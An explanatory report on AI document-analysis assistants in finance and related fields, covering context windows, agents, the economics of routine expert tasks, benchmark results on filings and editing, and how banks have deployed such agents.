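# AI document-analysis assistants and routine expert work: productivity, checking and the evidence on displaced tasks

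## What are document-analysis assistants, and what expert work do they take over?

A document-analysis assistant is an AI system that answers questions about long documents or drafts work from them. Banks, investors, law firms and accountants give these assistants annual reports, regulatory filings and contracts, and ask for the summaries, comparisons and calculations that trained staff used to produce. Some use general chatbots, and others buy products designed for their trade.

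AI assistants became able to process book-length documents on 11 May 2023, when Anthropic announced that its Claude model could take in 100,000 tokens of text at once (about 75,000 words), up from 9,000. To demonstrate this, its staff gave a version of the model called Claude Instant the full text of *The Great Gatsby*, with one line changed to say that the narrator, Mr. Carraway, was a software engineer working on machine learning tools at Anthropic. When asked what was different, the model answered correctly in 22 seconds. Anthropic estimated that an average person needs five hours or more just to read 100,000 tokens. The company also listed business uses, including digesting financial statements, analysing a company's strategic risks from its annual reports, and identifying risks and forms of argument across legal documents. According to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT rival Anthropic’s Claude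 can now read a novel* (2023), ChatGPT handled about 4,000 tokens at that time and OpenAI's GPT-4 about 33,000.

The Gatsby exercise was an easy test of analysis. A remark about machine learning stands out in a novel from 1925, and the original text was very probably in the model's training data. Finding one odd line is also much easier than judging whether a company's profits are sound. The advance was in capacity, since a reader could now give a model a whole book at once, and most annual reports would also fit.

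By late 2026, that capacity had grown about tenfold. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. The assistants now also act as agents, carrying out long tasks as well as answering questions.

### Tokens, context windows, retrieval and agents

Language models process text in tokens, and providers charge by the token. A token can be a single character, a short word or part of a longer one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates a token to about four characters, and 100 tokens to 60 to 80 English words.

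The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the much larger body of training text. The user's question, the documents, the earlier conversation and the answer must all fit inside it. So a model may have a good deal of general information about a company from its training but nothing on results published this morning until someone adds the filing to the window or the model looks it up.

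Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) equates 200,000 tokens with a little over 500 pages. At that rate, a 300-page annual report is roughly 120,000 tokens, which is slightly too long for the context window of May 2023 and fills about an eighth of a current one. OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million input tokens, so feeding in the report costs about $1.20.

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents for the relevant passages and giving only those to the model. Google's *Long context* explains that developers came to rely on retrieval because early models could process only 8,000 tokens at a time. Another way round the limit was to cut a document into pieces, have the model summarise each one, and then join the summaries. SiliconANGLE pointed out that each summary discards details before anyone knows whether a later chapter will make them important.

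Retrieval remains useful even with larger context windows. A bank's archive of filings is far longer than a million tokens. OpenAI doubles its input price once a request passes 272,000 tokens, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, a calculator or a spreadsheet. The model selects a tool, other software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model then selects the next step. Anthropic added an early version of this to Claude in November 2023, with examples that included a calculator, database queries and web search. GPT-6 Astra can search files, run program code and operate a computer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a model released in November 2026, describes work that goes on for days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds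 of others, and financial reports "that could take a week of effort". The Claude of May 2023 could answer a question about a filing that someone had pasted in, while an agent can fetch the filing, copy the figures into a spreadsheet, run the calculations and return a draft.

### What counts as routine

Routine expert work consists of tasks that need professional training but follow a known procedure. Examples include updating a financial model from a quarterly filing and checking a lease against a firm's standard terms. A trained person knows in advance roughly what the finished product will look like.

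Economists have long used "routine" in a narrower sense. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if machines could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their examples from office work were record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service, such as bank tellers provide. They called a task nonroutine if nobody understood its rules well enough to write them as computer code, and their examples were forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing people. They took the underlying idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

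Whether a task counted as routine had little to do with how hard people find it. Reading the handwriting on a personal cheque was nonroutine because no programmer could then specify how to do it. Reading a company report is not one of the paper's examples, but it was nonroutine by the same definition. The language programs of the time could turn simple sentences into database queries but failed on idioms or tangled syntax, and very few programs could draw inferences or form a persuasive argument. An analyst's arithmetic was routine in this sense, but the reading and interpretation around it were not.

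The distinction mattered because a prediction hung on it. In the paper's model, the output of the economy is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is labour spent on routine tasks, C is computer capital, N is labour spent on nonroutine tasks, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. R and C share a bracket because a computer can stand in for a routine worker, so when computing gets cheaper, pay for routine work falls with it. N stands outside the bracket. Cheap computing enlarges the bracket, and each hour of nonroutine work then produces more. Autor and colleagues found the pattern they expected in US data: from the 1970s to 1998 labour moved away from routine office tasks and towards analysis and dealing with people, most of all in the industries that took up computers fastest. On this account highly trained staff had little to fear from computers and a fair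 amount to gain.

Document-analysis assistants complicate that sorting because the model learns to read a footnote from a very large number of examples, without anyone writing out the rules. The 2003 paper allowed for this possibility, describing nonroutine tasks as ones that did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation and noting that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part. In the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) uses Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to distinguish AI from traditional computing. In terms of the equation, machines can now substitute for part of what used to be N, so the earlier conclusion that cheaper computing favours the expert does not necessarily hold for that part.

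### A quarterly update, step by step

An equity analyst follows a group of listed companies, forecasts their profits and advises investors on the shares. The companies publish results every quarter, and the analyst updates the coverage of each one. FINRA's *Research Analyst Qualification Examinations (Series 86 and 87) Content Outline* (2023), the syllabus for the exams that US analysts must pass to register, divides the job into five functions: collecting information, verifying and analysing it, valuation and forecasting, preparing reports, and presenting the research to clients and others. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, based the list on a study of analysts' daily work.

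Suppose a maker of industrial pumps increases its quarterly revenue from $2.0 billion to $2.1 billion and its operating profit from $160 million to $190 million, raising its profit margin from 8.0% to 9.0%. In a footnote, the company discloses that it now assumes its own machines will last longer. This lowers depreciation, the cost it records for wear on the machines, by $25 million in the quarter. Without the change, profit would have been $165 million and the margin 7.9%, slightly lower than in the previous quarter.

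| Step | What the analyst does for the pump maker | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Find the figures | Takes revenue, profit and depreciation from the filing | Procedural |
| Compare with last quarter | Works out 5% revenue growth and the rise in margin | Procedural |
| Read the footnotes | Finds the new assumption and sees that it explains the better margin | Finding it is procedural; seeing why it matters takes judgment |
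| Update the model | Enters the results and moves the forecast on by a quarter | Procedural, until an assumption has to change |
| Interpret | Decides whether the business is improving and whether the new assumption is reasonable | Judgment |
| Write the note | Summarises the results and argues a view of the shares | The summary is procedural; the argument takes judgment |
| Advise a client | Tells a pension fund whether the news should alter its holding | Judgment |

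The procedural steps still need training, because a person has to know what operating profit is and where a company discloses a change in depreciation. But an assistant can take over these steps without working the way an analyst does. Autor and colleagues made this point about cash machines, which replaced much of what bank tellers did although they could not verify a signature or chat while counting out the money. Similarly, an assistant can fill in the rows of a financial model without assessing the market for pumps.

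But the judgment steps depend on the procedural ones, so an omission in the procedural work can lead to a wrong judgment. Suppose the assistant reports that the margin rose to 9.0% but leaves out the footnote. The figure is correct but misleading. A trained analyst might wonder why profit grew so much faster than sales. A non-expert, someone who could not have produced the answer unaided, has much less reason to be suspicious. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting a wrong AI answer.

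### From automated tasks to lost jobs

Suppose the analyst belongs to a team that covers 60 companies and spends ten hours on each quarterly update, or 2,400 hours a year. The team hands the first two steps and the model update to an assistant. These used to take four of the ten hours, and an analyst now spends one hour reviewing the result. This is automation, in which the assistant does the task and a person at most reviews it. The analysts still read the footnotes themselves, but the assistant first marks every passage that has changed since last quarter. This is augmentation, in which a person still does the task with the assistant's help.

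If the footnotes take as long as before, each update now takes seven hours, and the team has freed 720 hours a year, somewhat more than a third of one full-time post. This is task displacement, which means that people have stopped spending paid time on a task because the assistant does it. Job displacement means that the employer has fewer people, or hires fewer, as a result. The example so far doesn't show whether that happens. The assistant does the same work whether the bank uses the freed time to cover 85 companies with the same staff or leaves the next junior vacancy unfilled.

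Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A test in which a model extracts figures correctly shows that automation is possible. Economists often add up such possibilities across an occupation to measure its exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or that people already use it to do. An occupation can be highly exposed even if many of its employers have never bought an assistant. A trial in which analysts finish sooner comes closer to showing that an assistant saves time at work, but it measures time only on the trial's own tasks. At the bank, a cautious reviewer might recalculate every figure by hand, which would eliminate the saving.

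An occupation can lose some of its tasks and still survive. Autor and colleagues compared the US government's job descriptions from 1977 with those from 1991 and found that, within the same job titles, occupations that adopted computers faster shed more of their routine office tasks. The effects on workers can also differ between occupations. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers automated routine tasks in both occupations, but the effects on pay and employment were opposite in the two. Autor and Thompson argued in *Expertise* (2025) that such effects depend largely on whether the remaining tasks require more or less expertise than the old mix.

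Inferring from lost jobs that assistants have taken over tasks is also unreliable. A bank that hires fewer junior analysts may have had a poor year for trading commissions or moved the work to a cheaper city. To attribute the lost jobs to assistants, a study would have to show that the software took over the juniors' tasks and that hiring fell by more than it would have without the software.

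## How do they work through a long report, and which analysis tasks do they get right?

To answer a question about a long report, an assistant converts the file into text and images, finds the relevant passages, follows cross-references, does any arithmetic and drafts the answer. Each step has its own typical errors, and an early error can pass through the later steps unnoticed.

Researchers at the data company Surge AI (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) catalogued these errors in *GDP.pdf*, using 100 questions that professionals in ten fields wrote about documents from their own work. The researchers kept a question only if at least two leading models had got it badly wrong. They then gave each question to 17 models, with the original PDF but no tools. Because they selected questions that models had already failed, the results show how models fail but not how often they fail in ordinary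 work.

### Converting the file

A PDF mainly records where characters and lines go on a page, so software often has to work out which number belongs to which row. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) explains that commercial services typically turn a PDF into an image of each page plus the extracted text. Each service does this differently, so a test on raw PDFs measures the conversion software as well as the model.

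The images matter because text extraction loses information. Mehta and colleagues profiled about 2,500 professional tasks, including 295 from finance and investing with a median length of 39 pages. Across all fields, about a third of the tasks depended mainly on charts, drawings, maps or other visual evidence, and another 15% drew about equally on text and images. If a map uses shading to show which areas a rule covers, the extracted text may contain the legend but not the shading.

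The most common error that Garre and colleagues found was reading the wrong cell, row or column of a table, especially one with merged cells or stacked headers. On a question about how the cost of a benefits plan changes when an employee adds a dependent, one model used the wrong band for length of service, and another chose the right band but reported numbers that were not in it. In financial documents, models took values from the adjacent column, and tables that ran over a page break tended to lose their alignment. A quarterly filing usually prints this year's figures beside last year's, so a model that reads the adjacent column can report a real number for the wrong period.

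On an engineering datasheet with logarithmic scales, models found the right plot but gave values far outside the range of its curves.

### Finding the right passages

If a document fits in the context window, the assistant can read all of it. The 100 GDP.pdf tasks ranged from 6,000 to 240,000 tokens when Mehta and colleagues prepared them for their own tests, so all of them would fit in the largest current windows. But models given a complete document can still overlook part of it. In Garre and colleagues' tests, they often failed to take the decisive footnote into account.

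The effect of length is unclear. Garre and colleagues found it a poor predictor of difficulty, and several of their hardest questions were single lines about one table or figure. In tests by Mehta and colleagues, Kimi-K2.7, a model that anyone can download, passed 17.9% of the tasks with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens and 8.3% of the longer ones. But the shorter group had only 28 tasks, and longer documents may also come with harder questions.

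Larger collections require retrieval. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 505 questions taken from official publications based on US national surveys. The agents received the raw data and documentation averaging 263,000 tokens. They could open specific pages, search for an exact keyword, or run a ranked search that scored passages by the words they shared with the query. GPT-5, the best model tested, matched about 69% of the published answers to within roughly 5%. It averaged 5.5 steps per batch of questions, while GLM-4.7 averaged 81 steps and matched 19%.

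The researchers attribute GPT-5's lead partly to its knowledge of naming conventions for survey variables, which let it guess useful search terms early on. Better models have since replaced all those tested, but the difficulty with search terms remains. If a company describes a change in depreciation as a "revision of estimated useful lives", a search for "depreciation policy" could miss that passage, and the model would then draft its answer without it.

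### Following one passage to another

Many questions need a series of lookups, where the result of one determines what to look up next. A serial number may determine which wiring diagram applies, or a footnote may qualify one row of a table. In the collection that Mehta and colleagues profiled, 70.9% of tasks needed at least two such lookups and 12.4% needed ten or more.

In one question, Garre and colleagues asked models for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The models had to sort a table several pages long by announcement date and apply a footnote that changed Mastercard's date, which took it out of the first five. Most models ignored the footnote and produced a fluent list in the wrong order.

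An insurance question involved a collision with a motorhome that someone lived in full time. The models correctly identified the driver at fault, read the policy's general promise of cover and concluded that the policy would pay. They never reached the exclusions, which ruled out cover for a vehicle used as a residence. An experienced reader of insurance policies would have known to look for them.

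Models also quoted sections of property deeds that a later amendment had replaced. The same problem can arise in finance when a company corrects last year's revenue. The old figure stays in the original filing, so an assistant that retrieves it will cite a genuine document for an outdated number.

Models also sometimes relied on general knowledge instead of the document. When asked about drilling into pipe made of a particular titanium alloy, every model recommended brad-point bits, although the document advised against them. In finance, an assistant could apply the usual definition of operating profit to a company that defines it differently.

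### Calculating and drafting

Agents usually pass arithmetic to a calculator or write a short program for it. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, give an example about the business division of Udemy, an online course provider. Its subscriptions were worth $527.20 million a year in the third quarter of 2025. The question asks how fast that total would grow over a year if existing customers kept 97% of their spending, the current rate for large customers, and new customers added $25 million:

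527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = 536.38

(536.38 − 527.20) / 527.20 = 1.74%

The tool will do this sum correctly every time, but the answer will still be wrong if the model enters the retention rate for all customers instead of the 97% for large ones.

The assistant then drafts the answer, often with citations. Garre and colleagues found that in legal documents the cited clause was usually real, but a different clause governed the question. Opening the citation would therefore confirm the quotation but would not reveal the error.

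A draft can also contain an answer with no support in the documents. When Garre and colleagues asked for information that was missing or redacted, most models invented a plausible answer. In tests of newer models, the analyst firm Signal65 found that Claude Fable 5.1 invented answers to 0.7% of the questions that could not be answered from the test documents, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

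### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has ten dependent steps and the assistant gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting them all right is

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

A team that updates its coverage of 60 companies every quarter produces 240 updates a year. At this rate, about 44 of them would contain at least one error. For 98% of the updates to be free of errors, the assistant would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

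On GDP.pdf, GPT-5.6 Sol met an average of 82.6% of the marking criteria per task but met all of them on only 30.7% of tasks, the best result in July 2026. Marking schemes in the related collection that Mehta and colleagues studied averaged about 11 criteria. If GDP.pdf's schemes are similar in length, independent errors would have left only about 12% of tasks fully correct. The higher actual figure suggests that errors cluster, with a model failing several criteria on some documents and none on others. Whole tasks therefore fail much more often than single steps, but assuming that errors are independent can exaggerate how many fail.

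The calculation also leaves out corrections. An agent can reopen a source, find a mismatch and start again, and developers can train it to do so more often. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi-K2.7 on 1,465 document tasks in two main rounds. In the first, the model answered each task, and a copy that had also received feedback on an earlier attempt scored each token of the answer. Training then shifted the model's predictions towards the copy's. In the second, the model wrote eight answers to each task, and training reinforced the ones that met more of the marking criteria.

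After training, Kimi-K2.7 passed 24.5% of GDP.pdf tasks, up from 11.0%, with answers of about the same length. Many of the corrected errors were about scope. Before training, the model treated one of six seaming stations as the whole machine in a question about parts, and in another task it calculated monthly totals from only the first of four weekly timesheets. Afterwards, it worked out the full extent of the material before answering.

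The training and test questions came from the same company, which probably helped. However, the model also improved on a different kind of task that required it to use tools and produce finished files. After training, it ran a program to check the finished file on only 14.9% of the tasks examined, up from 5.3% before.

### Which questions about company filings they get right

The most detailed scores for finance come from *Finance Agent* (2026), a test of entry-level financial analysts' work run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Version 2 has 927 expert-reviewed questions in nine categories. The published scores use 450 of these, which the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. Agents can search US regulatory filings and the web, read web pages, query downloaded documents, use a calculator and look up share-price histories. They have two hours per question,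 and each model takes the whole test three times.

Three language models mark each answer against a list of weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers without which the answer would be useless, and an answer that fails one scores zero. An answer that gets every dealbreaker right but misses a minor point worth 20% of the marks scores 80% under the main measure, which gives partial credit, and zero under the strict measure, which requires every check to pass.

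The table gives the best partial-credit score in each category on 29 October 2026, when Vals AI last updated this version. Different models led different categories.

| Category | Typical work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Analysing a company's reported results | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | Summarising and comparing business models, risks and strategy | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Extracting figures and calculating growth or ratios | 81.8% |
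| Market analysis | Relating share-price moves to news and company guidance | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | Examining what companies disclose in their filings | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | Reconciling official profit with management's adjusted figure | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Putting several companies' valuations on the same basis | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Working out the prices paid in past takeovers, relative to profit | 49.8% |
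| Financial modelling | Building a forecast or valuation from several inputs | 34.5% |

Models do best when they can get the answer from a filing with little interpretation. For the industrial pump maker in the earlier example, that includes finding the figures and comparing quarters. Their scores fall when they have to choose among accounting treatments, and again when they have to apply the same treatment to several companies.

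The low modelling score is partly due to strict marking. One question asked for a discounted cash flow model, which values a company by estimating its future cash flows and converting them to what they are worth today. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, took 34 turns and produced numbers close to the expected ones, but not close enough to earn credit. An analyst might still have found its spreadsheet a useful start.

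Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score, 65.4%, taking 16 minutes and costing $4.38 per question. On the strict measure, Vals AI gives the best result as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. Scores rose quickly during 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February, scored 43.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in use by the middle of the year, scored 57.9%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as state of the art on professional work, came 34th with 53.5%, behind several much cheaper models.

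Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2. On 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on it in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), at 69.5%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 67.7% on the new version, 2.3 points higher than on the old one, so the change of test may account for about half of the rise in the top score.

Scores from different tests are even harder to compare. The best score on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) was 64.4% in May, nearly the same as the final best on version 2, but version 1.1 had easier questions. One was how much the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The expert found two annual reports, added up three months in each and calculated a fall of 79%, from about 5.5 million shares to 1.2 million. Models did best on simple retrieval, which Vals AI described as easy but slow for analysts. Version 2 dropped the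 categories built around retrieval and allowed less rounding error.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.4% on the index's separate test of building complex financial models in Excel. That is more than twice the best modelling score on Finance Agent v2, but the tests use different tasks and marking, so neither score is enough to judge how well assistants build models in general.

Results in law and tax vary just as much. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% on Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), a test on long credit agreements that the company stopped running because scores had levelled off. Among the leading models in the November index, the best scores were 56.3% for legal research, 54.9% for questions on US corporate tax and 27.1% for producing long pieces of legal work.

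### Where an analyst's derivation goes wrong

BigFinanceBench, by Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, marks the steps as well as the final answer, so it can show which step failed. Its 52 question writers are finance specialists, mostly current or former investment bankers and private equity investors. They wrote 928 questions, and a separate specialist reviewed each one. The marking schemes contain 15,656 yes-or-no criteria in total.

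Dayforce, a software company, reported an adjusted operating profit of $410.5 million for 2024. One question asks whether that figure is too high if the reader counts capitalised software development as a real cost. Companies capitalise spending when they record it as an asset and spread the expense over later years. The adjusted profit left out this cost altogether, so the answer is to subtract the year's $90.1 million of development spending, which leaves $320.4 million. The subtraction is simple, and most of the marks go to earlier steps, such as identifying the right year and establishing what each of management's adjustments contains.

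The best of ten models earned 58.8% of the points, and none gave the correct final answer to more than 45% of the questions. On average, models scored about 16 percentage points higher on the steps than on final answers, so many wrong answers contained usable work. The three leading models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, now have successors, so current models may score higher.

Wang and colleagues then looked only at attempts in which the model had found every required figure and chosen every definition correctly. In these attempts, most models did about equally well at the remaining calculations. They differed mainly in how often they got all the figures and definitions right. This comparison cannot prove that better retrieval would remove the errors, because the attempts that got these right may have involved easier questions. But it fits the pattern in GDP.pdf, where models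 often went wrong before any calculation began.

The three leading models were within 0.3 points of each other overall, but each was best on about a third of the questions. Using a simple rule to choose a model by type of work and source earned 7.6% more points than using the best single model. If an employer tests an assistant on earnings questions, its ranking may therefore not hold for takeovers.

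### Producing and editing whole documents

Analysts also deliver reports, presentations and spreadsheets. These rarely have a single correct answer, so GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, compares models' work with professionals' work. According to the research group Epoch AI, it covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, including finance and insurance. An expert sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and ranks them.

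In OpenAI's original results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. That model is now several generations old. More recent rankings often come from GDPval-AA, a version that rates models against one another. The software firm Lushbinary gives Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1932 at its launch in 2026, compared with 1769 for GPT-5.5 and 1314 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ratings show rapid progress, but they don't measure how often the newer models would beat a professional.

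When Mehta and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 220 of the same tasks and used detailed marking, it earned an average of 76% of the available points. It earned at least 90% on 85 tasks, including full marks on 14, and no points on another 14. A manager handing over such work would often get a nearly finished document and occasionally get one with no value.

AI systems also scored below professional analysts on complete research reports. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a buyer's guide, cites Deep FinResearch Bench, in which analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and AI systems scored 2.31. Agents now rarely fail at some other jobs. In Signal65's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 tasks under a rule that required the whole task to be right. The results can differ this much because each organisation chose its own tasks, and Signal65 did not limit its selection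 to questions that earlier models had failed.

When an assistant edits an existing document, it may also damage parts that the user wanted to keep. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this damage with DELEGATE-52, a set of 310 editing environments in 52 professional fields. Each edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one case, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so software can measure the damage by comparing the two, without an expert's answer.

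The researchers ran 19 models through ten such round trips, or 20 edits. The three strongest, all from early 2026, lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average:

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

The losses behind these averages were very uneven. Models often completed round trips almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Such failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage, and GPT-5.4 had at least one in 55% of its runs. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, such as a changed amount.

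Document length and subject made a large difference. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9% of those ten times longer. Nearly all the models handled Python code without loss, while earnings statements were among the harder material. The four models tested with file and coding tools did about six points worse on average than without them, but Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up and note that a better one might give different results.

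The test is harsh in some respects, because its edits reorganise whole documents and the model can't compare its work with the original. Progress was also fast. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model tested, preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4 came out only 16 months later. The scores are for models from early 2026, several generations behind the current ones.

In routine work, it still matters whether an assistant only reads a document or also edits it. An assistant that extracts figures from a filing leaves the filing unchanged and uses a new one the next quarter. But if it edits the same financial model every quarter, an error it introduces will carry over into later quarters unless someone finds it.

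### What the scores leave out

Some features of these tests make assistants look worse than they would in ordinary use. GDP.pdf and BigFinanceBench use questions that were chosen because existing models had failed them. A bank's daily workload includes many easier requests, and an assistant would get a larger share of those right.

Other features of the tests make the assistants look better. Real instructions are often unclear, but test questions must be clear enough for markers to agree on the answers. BigFinanceBench required question authors to state any assumption that was not obvious and banned phrases such as "the latest quarter". Its agents could not ask for clarification. A manager who writes "update the Dayforce numbers" may not have decided which profit figure to use, and a good junior analyst would ask.

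Even a carefully written question can require a choice that it doesn't mention. One Finance Agent question asked whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care, depending on the plan. The model calculated that Centene spent 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, and answered that, company-wide, it owed nothing in either year.

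The answer passed every check, but an investor who read only its first line could conclude that Centene had no rebates to pay. The rule applies to individual plans, and the answer also included the liabilities Centene had recorded for plans below the minimum, which were $294 million at the end of 2025 and $238 million at the end of 2020.

Firms also have their own conventions. One bank may treat lease obligations as debt when it values a company, and another may not. BigFinanceBench aimed to limit its marking schemes to steps that at least 95 of 100 finance experts would consider necessary, which leaves out most such conventions. The agents also worked only from public sources, without the paid databases, old models and internal notes that analysts use. An assistant could therefore score well and still produce work that a particular firm would have to redo.

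Finally, the scores do not measure what a wrong number costs. Finance Agent's dealbreakers distinguish essential facts from minor ones within an answer, but an average over many questions does not reflect what each answer was for. Suppose one assistant makes a mistake in 12 of a team's 240 yearly updates, and an analyst catches and fixes each one for $200. That assistant is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes cost $2,400. Another makes only two mistakes in the same 240 updates, so it is right about 99% of the time, but both mistakes reach clients and cost the bank $100,000 in lost business.

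## Which tasks have banks and other firms handed to them?

Banks have given AI agents a good deal of monitoring, screening and back-office processing, often with a person approving the result before money moves. It is harder to tell how much of an analyst's own work they have handed over. Vendors sell agents for nearly all of it, but these products may have few users. Banks describe some of their deployments, and they have an incentive to pick the successful ones. Anthropic publishes statistics on what its users ask for, but these can't show who the users are or what they do with the answers.

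### What vendors offer

Anthropic released ten agent templates for finance on 5 May 2026. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the invitation-only launch in New York, where JPMorgan's chief executive appeared with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes templates that contain written instructions for the task, connections to the data it needs, and extra models that the main agent calls on for smaller jobs, such as choosing which companies to compare. A firm can change any of these to fit its own modelling conventions and approval rules, so the templates partly solve the problem of house style, provided someone at the firm can write the conventions down.

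Five of the templates are for research and client work. The pitch builder lists target companies, compares their valuations and drafts a pitchbook, the presentation a bank uses to win a client's business. The meeting preparer writes briefs before calls, the market researcher follows news about industries and companies, and the model builder creates and maintains financial models. The earnings reviewer reads filings and call transcripts, updates the model and flags anything that might change the analyst's view of the company. As described, the earnings reviewer covers every procedural step in the pump maker's quarterly update.

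The other five are for accounting and compliance. They check valuations, reconcile ledgers, close the books each month, review financial statements before an audit, and screen new customers' identity documents, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC) checks.

The list of tasks is a poor guide to what the models do well. In Vals AI's tests, models scored far lower on financial modelling and on comparing companies' valuations (a large part of building a pitchbook) than on earnings analysis. Anthropic was already selling agents for all three in May, built on an older model.

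A firm can run each template as a plugin or as what Anthropic calls a Managed Agent. The plugin runs in the software already on the analyst's desktop. The analyst gives it a list of targets and gets back a spreadsheet, a set of slides and a covering email. The Managed Agent runs on its own on Anthropic's servers, for example every night or across a whole portfolio of deals. It can work for hours, using only the tools the firm allows. Compliance staff can inspect a log of every tool call. The plugins were available to all paying customers at launch, while the Managed Agents were still in public beta.

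Anthropic says that in both cases users review and approve the work before it goes to a client or anyone acts on it. An analyst who works beside the agent can see which filing it opened and stop it when it picks the wrong year, but one who arrives in the morning to 60 finished updates has to reconstruct those steps from the log or trust that they were right.

The companies that sell financial data have mostly become suppliers to AI assistants. Claude can draw on FactSet, S&P Capital IQ, LSEG, Morningstar and PitchBook, among others, if the customer has access. The May release added more sources, including Third Bridge, which sells interviews with industry experts, and SS&C Intralinks, which hosts the confidential documents that buyers study before a takeover. Moody's built an application that runs inside Claude and offers its credit ratings and data on more than 600 million companies. These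 connections supply some of the paid data that the agents in BigFinanceBench lacked.

Anthropic also quotes satisfied customers. Walleye Capital, a hedge fund of 400 people, reports that every employee uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. FIS, which supplies technology to banks, is building an agent meant to cut money-laundering investigations from days to minutes. Walleye's figure covers any use of the tool, and FIS's is a goal for an unfinished product, so neither shows which tasks staff have stopped doing.

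### What banks say they use

In a June 2026 survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, 51% of banks were piloting AI agents (Almazora, 2026, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*). A pilot may involve a dozen people, so the figure is better evidence of interest than of work handed over. Individual banks' descriptions of their deployments are more informative.

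At UBS, AI agents gather information from client meetings, accounts and emails and send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day. An alert might be that a client's annuity is about to mature and the money needs to be reinvested. The adviser decides what to do, and once they approve a transaction, the agent can place the trade or transfer the money.

The adviser therefore still makes the decision but gives up the steps before and after it. Whether this displaces a task depends on whether anyone was doing it before. Advisers used to place the trades themselves or pass them to an assistant, so handing over that step probably frees paid time. But an adviser with several hundred clients can hardly have read every account and email each morning, so some of the alerts must come from checks that nobody was making.

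Morgan Stanley also uses agents for advisers' routine tasks. As of July, it planned to start testing assistants later in the summer that would deal with clients directly at any hour. Koren Maranca, who heads AI for the bank's wealth management business, promised human oversight at all times and ruled out letting agents make portfolio decisions on their own. The bank is also giving corporate clients' agents access to the systems that run those clients' employee share plans. Its executives expect these clients to eventually stop logging in and send agents to fetch the data instead. If that happens, much of the time saved will be at the client companies and won't show up in Morgan Stanley's headcount.

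BNY gives its agents login details, nicknames and a human manager. Chief executive Robin Vince described one, Payment Pete, which has daily tasks and a manager who trains it and checks its quality. Vince compared this to a performance review, which suggests that the manager mostly checks the agent's work as a whole instead of approving each item. That would be a looser rule than UBS's.

JPMorgan, which has disclosed the most, uses AI systems in its private bank to screen market activity, clients' positions and research overnight, so that bankers can spend more of the day with clients. AiNews reports that Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, credited these tools with a 20% rise in gross sales. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the rise came from the tools rather than from the markets or other changes at the bank. Waldron also said that the clearest productivity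 gains had been elsewhere, in software development and back-office operations, with client-facing roles coming later.

InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) reported in June that the bank would introduce more autonomous agents later in the year. Quartz (2026) quotes Waldron describing agents that "can run for an hour or two", compared with two or three minutes for earlier ones.

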